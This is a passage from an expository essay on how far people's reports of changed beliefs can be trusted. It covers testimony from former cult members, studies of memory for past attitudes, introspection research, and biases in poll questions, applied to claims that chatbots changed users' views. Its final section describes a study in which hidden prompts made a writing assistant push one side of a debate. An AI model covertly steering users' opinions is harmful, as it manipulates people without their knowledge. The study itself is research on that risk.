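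Ward did find exaggeration. One former member described the group so negatively, and one current member so positively, that he placed the truth somewhere between their accounts. Another former member became so emotional that Ward looked for corroboration, and later events confirmed much of what the man had said.

Ward had particular reason to doubt the granddaughter of the group's founder, David Berg, because she had a history of psychiatric problems and was close to people who wanted to destroy the group. When she described an exorcism that members had performed on her, he began to think it could not all be true. He later read the group's own account, apparently transcribed from a recording made at the time, and concluded that her description had been moderate. She had also passed up an easy chance to accuse a man of misconduct towards her.

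Several current members misled the court. One woman admitted that she would lie to protect the children. A man swore that an allegation about sexual videos was completely untrue, and the grandmother's side then produced the tapes. In material prepared for an Australian court, a young member had said how happy he was, although he wanted to leave and was afraid to tell his leaders. The group had taught its members that they could lie to protect its work. Current members of other groups may well be more honest, and satisfied chatbot users don't have leaders they are afraid to contradict.

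The second case involved the Gentle Wind Project, a group in Maine that sold "healing instruments" for mental and emotional problems. Jim Bergin and Judy Garvey left after 17 years and set up a website, where they wrote that the group had misused money, manipulated people and never carried out the scientific studies it advertised. The group sued them twice. A court dismissed the first lawsuit, and the second ended in October 2006 with a settlement that let them keep the website.

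The settlement does not prove that Bergin and Garvey were right, because no judge ruled on their claims and one of the leaders later said she had signed because she was exhausted and lacked money. A separate case brought by the state of Maine is better evidence. It ended that August in a consent decree (a court-enforced agreement), which records that leaders had falsely presented the instruments as scientifically proven, lent charitable funds to an officer's brother and failed to keep proper accounts. The decree supports what Bergin and Garvey had written about the science and the money, but it did not settle whether the group had manipulated them.

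Critics of Wilson chose these two cases to show that he was wrong. The cases refute the idea that courts can never rely on former members, but they don't show how often former members are right. Ward compared former members' stories with one another and with documents, so he did not "readily" trust these witnesses, to use Wilson's word.

Both sides of this dispute also had interests to protect. The Church of Scientology, which had many hostile former members, published Wilson's booklet. Cult-awareness organisations helped former members and needed the public to believe them. Much of the research defending former members, including the argument from these two cases, appeared in these organisations' journals.

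### Events and explanations

Most of the testimony that held up in court concerned events, such as what members did, what leaders claimed or where the money went. Wilson worried mainly about explanations of why people had joined and believed. He could be right to distrust those explanations even if former members usually describe events accurately.

One witness in Ward's court testified both that she had suffered sexual abuse from an early age and that Berg's letters to his followers had led her to accept it. Ward thought she painted the group as black as she could, but he still believed her about the abuse, writing that "even stripping away layers of blackness, the picture still remains black". The court could also read the letters, but nobody could observe what she would have thought without them as a child among adults who all followed Berg.

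The same difference appears in an 1875 memoir by Ann-Eliza Young, a former wife of the Mormon leader Brigham Young. *Apostates and the Legitimation of Repression* (Lewis, 1989) compares the stories of modern former members with earlier anti-Catholic and anti-Mormon horror stories. Some of those were fiction, but historians still cite Ann-Eliza Young's memoir. She blamed her former husband for a disastrous migration in 1856, when poorly supplied families set out for Utah pulling handcarts. At least 220 people died, and a modern historian of the journey agrees with her that it was a terrible blunder. She also described his almost superhuman power over her will when he courted her, which no record of the migration could confirm.

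Some claims combine an event with an explanation. If Garvey had said that false scientific claims kept her in the group for 17 years, the consent decree would support her account of the false claims but would not settle whether they kept her there. Likewise, a man may say he believed he had a special mission because a chatbot told him so. A stored conversation could confirm what the chatbot told him, but not that he would otherwise have stayed sceptical.

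Reports of events can be wrong too. Members of a support group may pick up details from one another, which is why Ward watched for borrowed stories. But a document or another witness can often show that a report of an event is false, while a mistaken explanation may pass every check.

### What blanket distrust costs

The philosopher Miranda Fricker gave another reason not to dismiss a whole class of witnesses. Her 2007 book *Epistemic Injustice* describes "testimonial injustice", in which prejudice leads a listener to give someone's word less credit than it deserves. This wrongs the speaker as a person who knows something, and the listener loses what she could have told him. If Ward had dismissed Berg's granddaughter because she had left and was angry, he would have wronged her and lost her testimony.

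Researchers have lost evidence by overlooking former members. In 1993 a team led by Lewis and the religious scholar Gordon Melton studied the Church Universal and Triumphant, an American religious group, without arranging to interview people who had left. Lewis met about 30 former members only at the end of the study, after a chance conversation. By then most of the team had gone home, and nobody investigated their allegations.

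Fricker's argument allows for doubting what a former member says, because doubt based on good evidence is not prejudice. A researcher can fairly question a former member's explanation of why she believed if he would question a contented believer's explanation in the same way. But doubting her description of what happened merely because she left would be unfair.

Fricker also describes people who cannot make sense of an experience because their society has no shared words for it. Her example is Carmita Wood, who left her job at Cornell University in the 1970s after a professor repeatedly molested her. When she applied for unemployment benefits, she could not explain why she had left. Women who met to compare such experiences then coined the term "sexual harassment".

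Contact with a movement's critics, such as in a support group, may make former believers' accounts more negative by helping them describe real mistreatment. It may also teach them a theory that does not fit what happened. To tell the two apart, an interviewer can ask a former believer to describe what happened, in order and in plain words, before asking what she would call it.

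## How well do people remember what they used to believe?

An interviewer who wants to know how much someone's beliefs changed usually has to ask them what they used to think. Sociologists seldom had a record of a convert's earlier beliefs to compare with the convert's memory, but psychologists can create one. They ask people what they believe, try to change their minds, and then ask them to recall their first answer.

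### Students who read about spanking

Wolfe and Williams ran two experiments with American psychology students. At the start of the semester, the students completed an online survey that asked, among many unrelated questions, whether spanking is an effective way to discipline a child. They answered on a nine-point scale, where 5 meant "unsure". Wolfe and Williams invited only students who had taken a clear side (1 to 3 or 7 to 9) to the laboratory. In the first experiment, 128 of them came 7 to 11 weeks after the survey.

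Wolfe and Williams randomly assigned each student a text of about 1,900 words that used research to argue for one side. One text reported that spanking makes children more obedient and that Sweden's ban on it had bad effects. The other described long-term harm to children and rejected the claims about Sweden. About half the students therefore read arguments against their own view. Afterwards the students answered the original question again. The experimenter took that sheet away and gave them another, on which they had to circle the number they had chosen at the beginning of the semester.

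Another 117 students took part in the second experiment. They read the texts on paper and could underline or take notes, as they might when studying for an exam.

Wolfe and Williams combined students from both sides by reversing the ratings of those who had believed in spanking. In this table, 1 therefore means the strongest support for a student's original view, and 9 means the strongest support for the opposite view.

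| Experiment and text | First answer | Answer after reading | Recalled first answer | Actual change | Perceived change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, opposing text | 2.23 | 4.02 | 3.58 | 1.79 | 0.44 |
| 1, agreeing text | 2.06 | 2.48 | 2.48 | 0.42 | 0.00 |
| 2, opposing text | 2.18 | 3.92 | 3.48 | 1.74 | 0.44 |
| 2, agreeing text | 2.33 | 2.65 | 2.75 | 0.32 | −0.10 |

Students who read an opposing text moved by almost 1.8 points on average. They then remembered their first answers as closer to their new beliefs than they had been, by 1.35 points in the first experiment and 1.30 in the second. These errors were about 75% as large as the actual change, so anyone who relied on the students' memories would have concluded that the text moved them by less than half a point.

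The texts caused only part of this error. Students who read a text they agreed with also misremembered their first answers, by 0.42 points in each experiment. Wolfe and Williams had picked students with extreme answers, so regression to the mean probably moved their later answers, and their guesses about the first one, towards the middle. Subtracting the figures for the text students agreed with roughly allows for this and leaves a change of about 1.4 points and a recall error of about 0.9, so students still failed to remember nearly two-thirds of the change.

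The students also had to recall one number from a long survey they had taken about two months earlier, which is harder than remembering which side they had been on. Someone could easily forget circling a 2 and still know that she had disapproved of spanking. And the average student who read an opposing text became less sure without crossing the middle of the scale, so the averages are weak evidence about people who change sides completely, as Ruth says she did on basic income.

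Students who recognised more of the text's sentences, or could list more of its evidence, remembered their first answers no better than the others did. Wolfe and Williams had expected that students who understood the text better might be more aware of its effect on them. In a later experiment, they asked some students for their old belief before their present one, and that made no difference either.

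### School buses and political opinions

Social psychologists had found the same error decades earlier. In 1973, George Goethals and Richard Reckman published an experiment on "bussing", the policy of sending American children to schools outside their neighbourhoods to achieve racial integration. They first asked high school students for their opinions on several social issues, including bussing. A couple of weeks later, according to *Our Secret Attitude Changes*, an article about the experiment, the students met in small groups with others who shared their view of bussing. Each group also included a confederate, someone working for the experimenters, who argued strongly for the opposite view.

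The students tended to move towards the confederate's position. When they tried to recall their original opinions, their answers were closer to their new opinions than to what they had said at the start. A student who had opposed bussing and then came to support it was therefore likely to remember having been fairly favourable all along.

Both experiments lasted only weeks, and in both the researchers tried to change people's minds. In 1986, the political scientist Gregory Markus reported a similar bias over nine years, without trying to change anyone's mind. He used surveys in which interviewers asked the same Americans about political issues in 1973 and 1982. In 1982, the interviewers also asked people to recall their 1973 positions. The positions people recalled were generally closer to their 1982 opinions than to their actual 1973 answers.

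### Two assumptions about change

Many converts overstate how much they have changed, so memory does not always err toward understating change. In 1989, the psychologist Michael Ross proposed an explanation for both errors. He argued that people seldom retrieve an old opinion directly from memory. They usually infer it by starting from what they think now, which is easy to recall, and then asking themselves whether they have any reason to believe they used to think differently.

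Their answer depends on what Ross called an implicit theory, an assumption about whether people like them change in this respect. Someone who assumes that her political opinions are stable will report an old opinion close to her present one, while someone who believes that an event changed her will report one further from it. The method works well when the assumption is right, but it fails when a person has changed without knowing it, or has stayed the same while believing that something changed her.

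Ross thought that the students in the bussing experiment had assumed their opinions were stable. Wolfe and Williams suggest that their own students may have done the same, but they also propose a simpler explanation, which is compatible with the first. A student who has just read 1,900 words about spanking has the arguments fresh in her mind, and they may shape whatever she says about the topic, including what she used to believe.

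People make the same mistake when nobody has tried to persuade them of anything. *Retrospective and Concurrent Self-Reports* (Schwarz, 2007) describes a study of patients with chronic pain who kept daily diaries. When researchers asked the patients about the previous week, those in a lot of pain at the time remembered the week as worse than their diaries showed, and those in little pain remembered it as better. People's memories of how much they used to drink or smoke also depend heavily on how much they drink or smoke now.

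The best-known evidence for the opposite error comes from Michael Conway and Ross, who tested a study-skills course in 1984. They asked students who wanted to take the course to rate their own skills, then randomly gave some of them places and put the rest on a waiting list. The course did not improve the students' skills on any objective measure. When it ended, they asked everyone to recall their first ratings as accurately as possible. Students who had taken the course remembered rating their skills lower than they actually had, which made it look as though the course had worked. Those on the waiting list showed no such bias.

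Schwarz reports a similar result for back pain. Patients recorded their pain before a treatment programme and afterwards remembered it as worse than they had recorded. He says the most efficient way to inflate a treatment's apparent success rate is to ask patients whether they feel better than before. Like the students on the course, people who use a chatbot to become better writers or more independent thinkers expect to improve, and they can satisfy that expectation by remembering themselves as worse than they were.

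Ross's explanation also fits the converts. The Buddhists in Snow's fieldwork had learned to contrast their old lives with their new ones, so they had reason to assume that they had changed. Laboratory readers have no such reason, because most people don't expect a single text to change their views on raising children. The neo-pagans had learned to assume stability, which would explain why they understated how much they had changed.

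Researchers can test this explanation more fairly by establishing people's assumptions separately from their memory errors. If they inferred the assumptions from the errors, no result could count against the theory, because it can explain errors in both directions. Conway and Ross established the assumption separately by deciding at random who took the course. Ross and two colleagues did so another way in a 1989 study that Schwarz describes. Women kept daily diaries of their moods and physical symptoms, and later tried to recall a particular day. Those who regarded menstruation as distressing remembered feeling worse during their periods than they had written at the time, but this belief did not distort their memories of other days.

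These tests support the theory, but it can predict a person's error only if we know which assumption that person makes. *Implicit Theories and Context in Personal Recollection*, a study of how Romanians remember their political and economic past, points out that Ross accepted that people apply these assumptions only under some conditions but did not explore them.

People who volunteer accounts of a chatbot changing their beliefs already think that they changed, and this is likely to make them remember their old opinions as further from their present ones than they were. People who assume that they have stayed the same have no change to report. Volunteered accounts will therefore probably contain more exaggerated changes than understated ones, even if understatement is more common among users as a whole.

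### How much a memory error distorts the change

Suppose that memory pulls a person's recalled baseline some fraction *w* of the way from the measured baseline towards the present belief:

recalled baseline = measured baseline + *w* × actual change

It follows that:

perceived change = (1 − *w*) × actual change

If *w* is 0, the person remembers her old belief correctly and perceives the whole change. If *w* is 1, she thinks she has always believed what she believes now, so she perceives none of the change. For the students who read a text about spanking that opposed their views, *w* was about 0.75.

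Ruth is now at 7. Suppose the old survey recorded her at 3 instead of 5, so she really moved four points. If *w* is 0.5, she will recall having been at 3 + 0.5 × 4 = 5 and report a change of 7 − 5 = 2 points. If she misremembers as badly as the students did, she will recall a 6 and report a change of one point.

Now suppose Ruth believes the chatbot transformed her politics. She reasons that she must once have strongly opposed basic income, and remembers her earlier position as 1. She reports a change of 7 − 1 = 6 points, although she moved by only four. In the formula, *w* is −0.5, because her memory has shifted away from her present view by half of the actual change.

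The formula can't describe the students on the study-skills course. Their skills had not changed, and any multiple of zero is zero, yet they perceived an improvement. Their faith in the course must have lowered the recalled baseline by an amount that did not depend on any real change. If *c* stands for that amount, then for someone who believes she has moved up the scale:

perceived change = (1 − *w*) × actual change + *c*

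Both errors can affect the same person. With *w* at 0.5 and *c* at 2, Ruth would leave out two points of real change and add two that never occurred. She would report four points, which is correct only because the two errors happened to cancel out.

Researchers cannot apply a standard correction to people's accounts because some people underreport how much their beliefs changed and others overreport it. A reported change of two points could come from someone who moved four points and remembers half of it, or from someone who did not move at all but is sure the chatbot must have had some effect.

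### Explaining an opinion one never held

People can misremember what they think even minutes after saying it. Researchers at Lund University in Sweden discovered this by secretly swapping people's choices. In their first such experiment, published in 2005, people looked at two faces and picked the one they found more attractive, and the experimenters sometimes presented the other face as the one they had picked. People often didn't notice the swap and explained why they preferred the face they had rejected. The researchers call this choice blindness.

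*False Beliefs and Confabulation Can Lead to Lasting Changes in Political Attitudes* (Strandberg, Sivén and colleagues, 2018) applied the method to politics. In the study, 140 people rated 12 statements on a tablet, such as a proposal that the Swedish state should take over elementary schools from municipalities. An experimenter then went through four of the answers with each participant. The tablet had secretly moved two of them to the opposite side of the scale, so that someone who had agreed with a proposal now appeared to have disagreed.

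Participants read each statement aloud, said where their mark was and what it meant, and could press a button to change it. They corrected only about half of the altered answers. Half of the participants also had to explain each position, and those who had accepted an altered answer gave reasons for a view opposite to the one they had stated shortly before.

All participants then rated the issues again, later in the same session and about a week afterwards. Both times, their opinions had shifted towards the false answers, and the shift was considerably larger among those who had given reasons. Strandberg and colleagues found the same pattern in a second experiment with 232 people. Participants with stronger analytical skills corrected more of the altered answers, but those who were more involved in politics did not.

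Some participants may have noticed the switch and kept quiet out of politeness, but that would not easily explain why their opinions were still different a week later. It is less clear how long such shifts last. Strandberg said in an interview for *Experimentally manipulated changes to political attitude can last over time* (Dolan, 2018) that researchers still need to study longer periods and what happens when people encounter other arguments.

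Participants in these experiments explained why they held a view, not why they had changed it, so applying the result to interviews about change is an extrapolation. But an interviewer who asks Ruth, "You used to be against basic income, so what did the chatbot say that won you over?" is giving her an old opinion and a cause, and asking for reasons that connect them. She may accept both, as many participants accepted the altered answers, and become more convinced of them as she explains. Her present opinion may also shift, although she can report that better than any other part of her account.

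An interviewer can reduce this risk by asking the person for her present opinion first, then her old one, and writing down both before asking why they differ. An interviewer who has an old record of her views should show it to her only after she has answered from memory. Otherwise she may repeat the record, which wouldn't test her memory. Even careful questions won't help if she has already explained the change many times to friends, a journalist or a support group.

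### When memory does better

Schwarz writes that people can accurately report rare and important events, such as how many times they have divorced, if interviewers give them enough time. When interviewers rush, people leave surprising gaps in their answers. In one study from the 1960s, 42% of a sample of patients failed to mention an overnight hospital stay when asked about it a year later.

Interviewers can help people remember by using an event history calendar. The person first marks long periods, such as a job or a marriage, and then places smaller events within them, correcting earlier entries as more details come back. Schwarz reports that people who do this can usually recall and date events quite accurately. The calendar could help Ruth establish whether she lost her job before or after she began talking to the chatbot. It is less likely to help with a gradual change of opinion, because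 she may not have become a supporter on any particular day.

Prompts that help people remember events may make their memory of opinions worse. *Testing a Cue-list to Aid Attitude Recall in Surveys* (van der Vaart, 2009) provides the clearest evidence. In 1987, interviewers asked 1,187 young adults in the Netherlands how they felt about the prospect of becoming or remaining unemployed, on a scale from 1 (very unpleasant) to 5 (very pleasant). In 1991, interviewers asked the same people to recall their answers. About 57% gave the same number as before, but many could have guessed it, because 88% of the original answers had been "unpleasant" or "very unpleasant".

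Interviewers read a list of good and bad aspects of unemployment, such as more spare time and boredom, to a random half of the respondents before asking how they used to feel about unemployment. Among those who had been unemployed in 1987, the average error was 1.10 points with the list and 0.65 without it. Those who heard the list remembered feeling more positive about unemployment than they had said at the time. Van der Vaart had expected the list to help this group by reminding them of what their lives had been like. It made little difference to everyone else. Only 91 respondents had been unemployed, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

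Van der Vaart suspects that the list reminded these people of real advantages they had overlooked while they were out of work, and that they then judged unemployment again instead of remembering how they had judged it before. An interviewer who tried to help Ruth by listing the arguments for and against basic income could produce the same error, because she would weigh them as the supporter she is today.

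Asking people how sure they are is more useful. On a five-point scale, Dutch respondents who felt certain of their recalled answer were wrong by an average of 0.48 points, compared with 0.67 among those who felt uncertain. Uncertain respondents also tended to remember a rosier view of unemployment than they had held, while certain respondents erred in both directions almost equally. Confidence is therefore worth recording, but an average error of about half a point is still large on this scale.

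Sometimes a person has no settled opinion to remember. In the 1960s, the political scientist Philip Converse found that people's answers to some survey questions varied almost randomly from one survey to the next (described in Lowenthal and Loewenstein, 2001). He called such answers "non-attitudes", and found much more stable answers on issues with symbolic importance. Wolfe and Williams raise the same possibility about their students, most of whom probably had no children and may have formed a view of spanking only when they took the survey.

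How a researcher should treat an old record depends on whether the person had a settled view when it was made. If Ruth had campaigned against basic income for years, a survey answer of 3 would be good evidence of what she thought, and remembering it as a 5 would be a failure of memory. But if she had never considered the policy until the survey asked about it, her answer was close to a guess. She might have given a different number a week later without talking to a chatbot or changing her mind.

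## Can people say what moved them, and by how much?

Someone who remembers her old opinion perfectly still has to work out why it changed. In *Telling More Than We Can Know*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) argued that people usually work this out by asking what would plausibly cause such a change, and then mistake their answer for a memory of what happened in their minds.

In one of their experiments, 152 students read an extract from John Updike's novel *Rabbit, Run* in which a drunken woman accidentally lets her baby drown in the bath. Some students read the whole extract. Others read it without a passage about the mess in the baby's crib, without a description of the baby, or without either. All then rated the extract's emotional impact.

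Neither passage made a detectable difference. On a seven-point scale, the average ratings with and without each passage differed by less than 0.1. The experimenters then showed the students the two passages and asked how each had affected them. Of those who had read the passage about the crib, 86% said it had increased the impact. Students who had not read the passages predicted almost exactly the same effects, so the readers seem to have relied on a theory anyone could have supplied, such as that vivid details make a sad scene sadder.

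The passage could have affected individual readers even if its average effect was zero. But if it really increased the impact for 86% of them, it must have reduced it about six times as much, on average, for the rest. Nisbett and Wilson acknowledged that some students may have said what they thought the experimenters wanted to hear.

People can also be right about what influenced them. Nisbett and Nancy Bellows gave women a file about an applicant for a counselling job. They varied five details, including whether the applicant had excellent grades, was attractive or had spilled coffee during her interview. The women's reports of what had affected their rating of her intelligence matched the actual effects almost perfectly, with a correlation of 0.94. For how much they liked her, the correlation was −0.31. Other people, who guessed how such details would affect them without seeing the file,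 did about as well on intelligence and as badly on liking.

Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people name the right cause when it is the obvious one. People readily link good grades to intelligence, but few would guess that expecting to meet someone makes them like her more. The correlations are rough because each covers only five details, and a later reanalysis of the same data found evidence that the women had some access to their own thinking.

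This comparison with outsiders could also help test people's accounts of how AI changed their minds. Ruth says the chatbot won her over by answering her worry that people would stop working. A researcher could ask people who have never used the chatbot what would most likely change an opponent's mind about basic income. If most of them also mention work, Ruth may still be right, but her explanation is no better evidence than a stranger's guess.

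### Thoughts people can report

The psychologists Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon thought that this research had asked people for the wrong information, and too late. They proposed in *Verbal Reports as Data* (1980) that people can report whatever they are paying attention to, because it is in short-term memory. A few seconds of other mental work can remove it, and people then have to search their long-term memory and may fill any gaps by guessing.

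Reports made during a task can be very accurate. In one experiment, people sorted illustrated cards and said beforehand which rule they were following. They put the card where they had said they would on all but 11 of 34,408 trials. In another, the reasons people gave for placing a card were consistent with where they put it on all but 2 of 1,962 trials.

Nisbett and a colleague told participants that they had tolerated more electric shock than average and asked them why. As Ericsson and Simon pointed out, the participants could not answer from memory, because the answer depended on a comparison with people in another group. Likewise, no student had read the Updike extract for the first time both with and without the passage about the crib, so none could remember what difference the passage made.

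Nisbett and Wilson disagreed with Ericsson and Simon less than their papers' titles suggest. Nisbett and Wilson accepted that people know what they are attending to, what they feel and what they plan to do. Ericsson and Simon accepted that people often invent explanations when they have no relevant memory. Psychologists still argue about how much unnoticed influences affect decisions, but both sides of the original dispute could agree that people's reports of recent thoughts are much more reliable than their accounts of what caused a change.

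If Ruth typed "I hadn't thought of that" when she read the chatbot's reply about work, her message would be close to the reports that Ericsson and Simon recommend. It would show that she noticed the argument and liked it, but not whether or how much it changed her mind.

### When people report their opinion instead of the change

The way pollsters ask people how something affected their views makes this inference harder. In 2017, Roy Moore, the Republican candidate for the US Senate in Alabama, was accused of sexually abusing underage girls. A polling firm asked 575 voters whether the allegations made them more or less likely to support him, and 29% said more likely. Many commentators took the answer literally and were appalled.

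The firm had used the change format, which asks whether something made the respondent more or less favourable to a view. Graham and Coppock found nearly 200 such questions in American polls from 2017 and 2018. They suggest that voters whose support for Moore had not changed used the only question available to say that they supported him anyway.

This error is called response substitution. Graham and Coppock illustrate it with a restaurant customer who liked the service but hated the food. If a survey asks only about the service, the customer may rate it as terrible so that somebody hears about the food. Similarly, a person asked how much her opinion has changed may use the question to report how strongly she holds it.

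If people use the change question to express their opinion, they should claim less change once they have already stated it. Graham and Coppock tested this by asking some respondents, chosen at random, to rate their support for a politician or policy before answering the change question. The share who reported any change was about 10 percentage points lower in this group than among other respondents. The difference was 13.5 points among Democrats and 7.9 among Republicans, according to the article's *Errata*, but only 2.2 among independents, who may have had less party loyalty to express.

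The drop was especially large for a question about Kevin Kelly, a moderate Republican who had endorsed Donald Trump. When the change question came first, 59.5% of Republicans said the endorsement made them more likely to support Kelly, compared with 31.9% of those who had already rated their support for him. Each percentage comes from fewer than 50 people, so the size of the drop for this question is uncertain.

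### How a change question can make people look polarised

A famous finding in psychology rests on people's own reports of how their views changed. In 1979, Charles Lord, Lee Ross and Mark Lepper recruited 48 students, half of them supporters of the death penalty and half opponents. Each student read about two studies, one suggesting that the death penalty deters murder and one suggesting that it does not. The researchers then asked them how their views had changed. Supporters said they had become more supportive, and opponents said they had become more opposed. The same mixed evidence seemed to have driven the two sides further apart, an effect known as attitude polarisation.

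Asking people directly about change is useful because ratings before and after could miss a view that hardened. Someone who has already chosen the highest number on a scale can't choose a higher one later. But response substitution would lead people to report hardening even if nobody's view had hardened. Supporters of the death penalty would say "more supportive" because they support it, and opponents would answer in the opposite direction because they oppose it.

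Later researchers compared the two measures. In a 1993 study by Arthur Miller and colleagues, students again said they had moved further apart, but their ratings before and after did not show the same polarisation. Geoffrey Munro and Peter Ditto studied the question again in 1997, using research about homosexuality. Such comparisons have produced inconsistent results, and the polarisation people report has not reliably appeared in measured change.

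On one of their topics, the death penalty, Graham and Coppock told people that murder rates had followed very similar trends in states with and without it. According to the table reprinted in *Errata*, 35% of Democrats then said they had become less supportive of the death penalty and 10% more supportive. Among Republicans, 8% said they had become less supportive and 24% more. Taken literally, these answers mean that the same fact moved the two parties in opposite directions. But other experiments that Graham and Coppock cite suggest that the same evidence usually moves people on different sides in the same direction.

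A survey about AI could easily repeat this mistake. Suppose a researcher asks chatbot users whether their conversations have made them more or less supportive of gun control. Supporters may answer "more" and opponents "less" simply to state their positions. The answers would then look like evidence that chatbots polarise their users, even if no user's views had changed.

### Replacing one question with two

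To answer a change question, people must work out what they think and what they would otherwise have thought, then compare the two. In the counterfactual format that Graham and Coppock recommend, people report the two opinions separately and the researcher calculates the difference.

To check the answers, the researchers needed information that most people had not heard before, such as an accusation of sexual harassment against Tony Cornish, a Republican state legislator in Minnesota. They randomly assigned people to read a profile of Cornish with or without the accusation. Everyone rated, on a seven-point scale, how likely they were to support him against a moderate Democrat. The difference between the two groups' first answers gave the average effect of the accusation. Each person then imagined having read the other version and answered again, while a separate group answered a change question.

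| Method | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| Change question | 87% less likely, 2% more likely | 24% less likely, 19% more likely |
| Counterfactual pair | −0.49 points | −1.07 points |
| Experiment | 0.02 points | −2.01 points |

In the experiment, Cornish lost support only among Republicans, probably because few Democrats had been willing to support him in the first place. Answers to the change question wrongly indicated that he had lost support mainly among Democrats. Answers to the counterfactual pair correctly showed a bigger loss among Republicans than among Democrats, but they captured only about half of the Republican loss and showed a loss among Democrats that had not occurred.

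Graham and Coppock repeated the comparison for ten pieces of information and both parties, which gave 20 tests. The change format gave an effect in the opposite direction from the experiment in 12 tests, and the counterfactual format did so in 3. *Errata* leaves these counts unchanged but corrects the article's description of the counterfactual format's three errors. In two of them, neither the counterfactual estimate nor the experimental one was clearly different from zero. In the third, Democrats wrongly imagined a loss of half a point in Cornish's case.

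These counts show which format is better, but they make matching the direction of an effect seem more informative than it is. If a piece of information has almost no effect, chance can decide whether an experiment's estimate is slightly positive or slightly negative, so a survey can give the opposite sign without being seriously wrong. Comparing the size of the effect is a stricter test, and in 6 of the 20 comparisons the counterfactual estimate differed from the experimental one by more than chance would readily explain. Graham and Coppock therefore describe the format as a measure of people's possibly mistaken beliefs about an effect.

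### Trump's indictment and conviction

Surveys about well-known events are harder to check, because almost everyone has already heard the news. In June 2023, federal prosecutors indicted Donald Trump on charges of mishandling classified documents. For *Did Trump's Indictments Rally His Base?*, Barari, Coppock and colleagues (2025) surveyed 5,011 Americans later that month and randomly assigned half to each format.

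Among people who planned to vote in the Republican primary, 43% said the indictment made them more likely to vote for Trump, and 16% said less likely. Their answers to the counterfactual pair of questions suggested a small loss instead. On average, they put their chance of voting for him at 64.1% and guessed it would have been 65.7% if they had not known about the indictment. By their own estimates, the indictment also made them slightly more likely to think he had mishandled documents. The two formats gave more similar answers among people who planned to vote in neither party's primary, which fits response substitution, since these people had weaker loyalties to express.

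Barari and colleagues could compare the formats with each other but not with any individual's earlier opinion. The closest outside check was an average of polls in which Trump's primary support slipped from 53.8% to 53.5%, while his main rival was also struggling. Barari and colleagues also warn that some people may have given the same number twice because they weren't paying attention, or let their first answer influence their second. Either would make the counterfactual format underestimate change, so a small estimate is not necessarily accurate.

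Political scientists got a better check the following year. They were interviewing a panel of about 6,000 Americans every four weeks, in eight rounds, when a New York jury convicted Trump on 34 felony counts on 30 May 2024. About 38% of the panel had already answered the fifth round, and the other 62% answered it after the verdict. The researchers could therefore take people who had supported Trump in the previous round and compare those who had heard the verdict with those who had not.

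| Method | Estimated effect on voting for Trump among his earlier supporters |
|---|---|
| Change measured by the panel | 1.5-point rise, not clearly different from zero |
| Change question after the verdict | About a 6-point rise |
| Counterfactual pair before the verdict | 8- to 10-point fall |

Asked the change question, 60.5% of these earlier supporters said the verdict made them *much* more likely to vote for Trump, and only about 2% said it made them less likely. The researchers estimated the 6-point rise by comparing the share of the "much more likely" group who stayed with him to the share who did so among those who reported no effect.

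The counterfactual pair of questions also predicted people's behaviour badly. In the round before the verdict, the researchers asked people how they would vote if the jury found Trump guilty and how they would vote if it did not. About a tenth of his supporters said they would vote for him only if he was not guilty. If their predictions had been correct, they would have abandoned him after the conviction.

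The verdict did not drive these supporters away. Before it, they were already about 29 points less likely than his other supporters to still be planning to vote for him, and the gap was almost exactly the same among people who answered afterward. Their answers to the hypothetical questions had identified them as lukewarm supporters but had not predicted how they would react. This looks a lot like response substitution, which the counterfactual format was supposed to reduce.

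The panel and the hypothetical questions measure slightly different things, however. People often expect an event before it happens, and the expectation may already have influenced them. Suppose that a supporter thinks a conviction has probability *p*, that his earlier enthusiasm reflects this expectation, and that nothing else changes. Then:

change after the verdict = (1 − *p*) × effect of conviction rather than acquittal

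If a supporter was 80% sure that Trump would be convicted, and a conviction would lower his enthusiasm for Trump by 10 points, he would have lost 8 of those points before the verdict, and the panel would record a fall of only 2 points when it arrived. But the researchers looked separately at supporters who had not expected a conviction, and found no fall among them either. The difference in what the methods measure therefore can't explain the result.

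The panel is a weaker test of the counterfactual format for past events because it asked for forecasts. People in the panel had to imagine both answers, whereas those Barari and colleagues asked about the indictment gave their actual opinion as one answer and had to imagine only the other. Still, the panel result is a reason not to treat the difference between two hypothetical answers as a measurement.

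Small differences in wording can change how influential Trump's conviction appears. In a New York Times/Siena poll in June 2024, 10% of voters said the conviction made them more likely to support him and 19% said less likely. When YouGov (2024) asked registered voters whether the verdict had led them to rethink their vote, only 7% said it had.

### What Ruth would have to imagine

A researcher might ask Ruth a change question such as "Have your conversations with the chatbot made you more supportive of basic income, made you less supportive, or made no difference?" She would probably answer "more supportive". A lifelong supporter whose view the chatbot had not changed at all might give the same answer, so the researcher could not tell from the answers which of them had changed.

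The counterfactual pair would begin with "How strongly do you oppose or support basic income, from 1 to 9?" The interviewer would then ask, "Suppose you had never used the chatbot. How would you have answered that question today?" A lifelong supporter could now give two high numbers. If Ruth answers 7 and then 3, she is claiming that the chatbot moved her four points toward support, and the researcher can at least see how she reached that figure.

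Ruth's second answer would still be a guess. Ericsson and Simon point out that people cannot answer questions about hypothetical states from memory, because they never experienced those states. The people who read about Cornish only had to set aside one accusation they had just learned, and many misjudged its effect. Ruth has to imagine three months without the conversations and decide what she would have done instead.

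Ruth may make the task easier by repeating her remembered opinion, as if nothing else could have changed her mind. An interviewer can expose that assumption by asking for the remembered opinion separately and then asking what else happened during those months. After Ruth mentions the job, the interviewer could reasonably ask her to reconsider her second answer, though the revised answer would also be a guess.

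The interviewer also cannot divide the change among its causes by asking two questions about each. Suppose Ruth moved from 5 to 7 because she lost her job and used the chatbot, and would have stayed at 5 if either had not happened. She could correctly say that each was responsible for two points, but those answers add up to four points when she moved only two.

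## Do people notice when an AI has shifted their views?

Unlike Ruth, researchers running a randomised experiment don't have to guess what people would think without the AI system, because they can measure it in a comparison group. If they also ask users whether the system influenced them, they can compare the users' impressions with the measured effect.

A person may notice that an AI's output favours one side, that it seems meant to persuade her, or that her own opinion has moved. She can easily recognise a one-sided argument and wrongly assume that she resisted it. In most of the experiments, researchers asked people what they thought of the AI. They less often asked whether people's own views had changed, which is what accounts like Ruth's are about.

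### Writing with a biased assistant

Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023), in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, asked 1,506 Americans to write a short post on whether social media is good for society. About a third wrote unaided. The others had a writing assistant, based on the language model GPT-3, that suggested how to continue whenever they paused. For half of this group, hidden prompts made the assistant suggest text arguing that social media is good for society, and for the other half, text arguing that it is bad. Participants could accept a suggestion word by word or ignore it.

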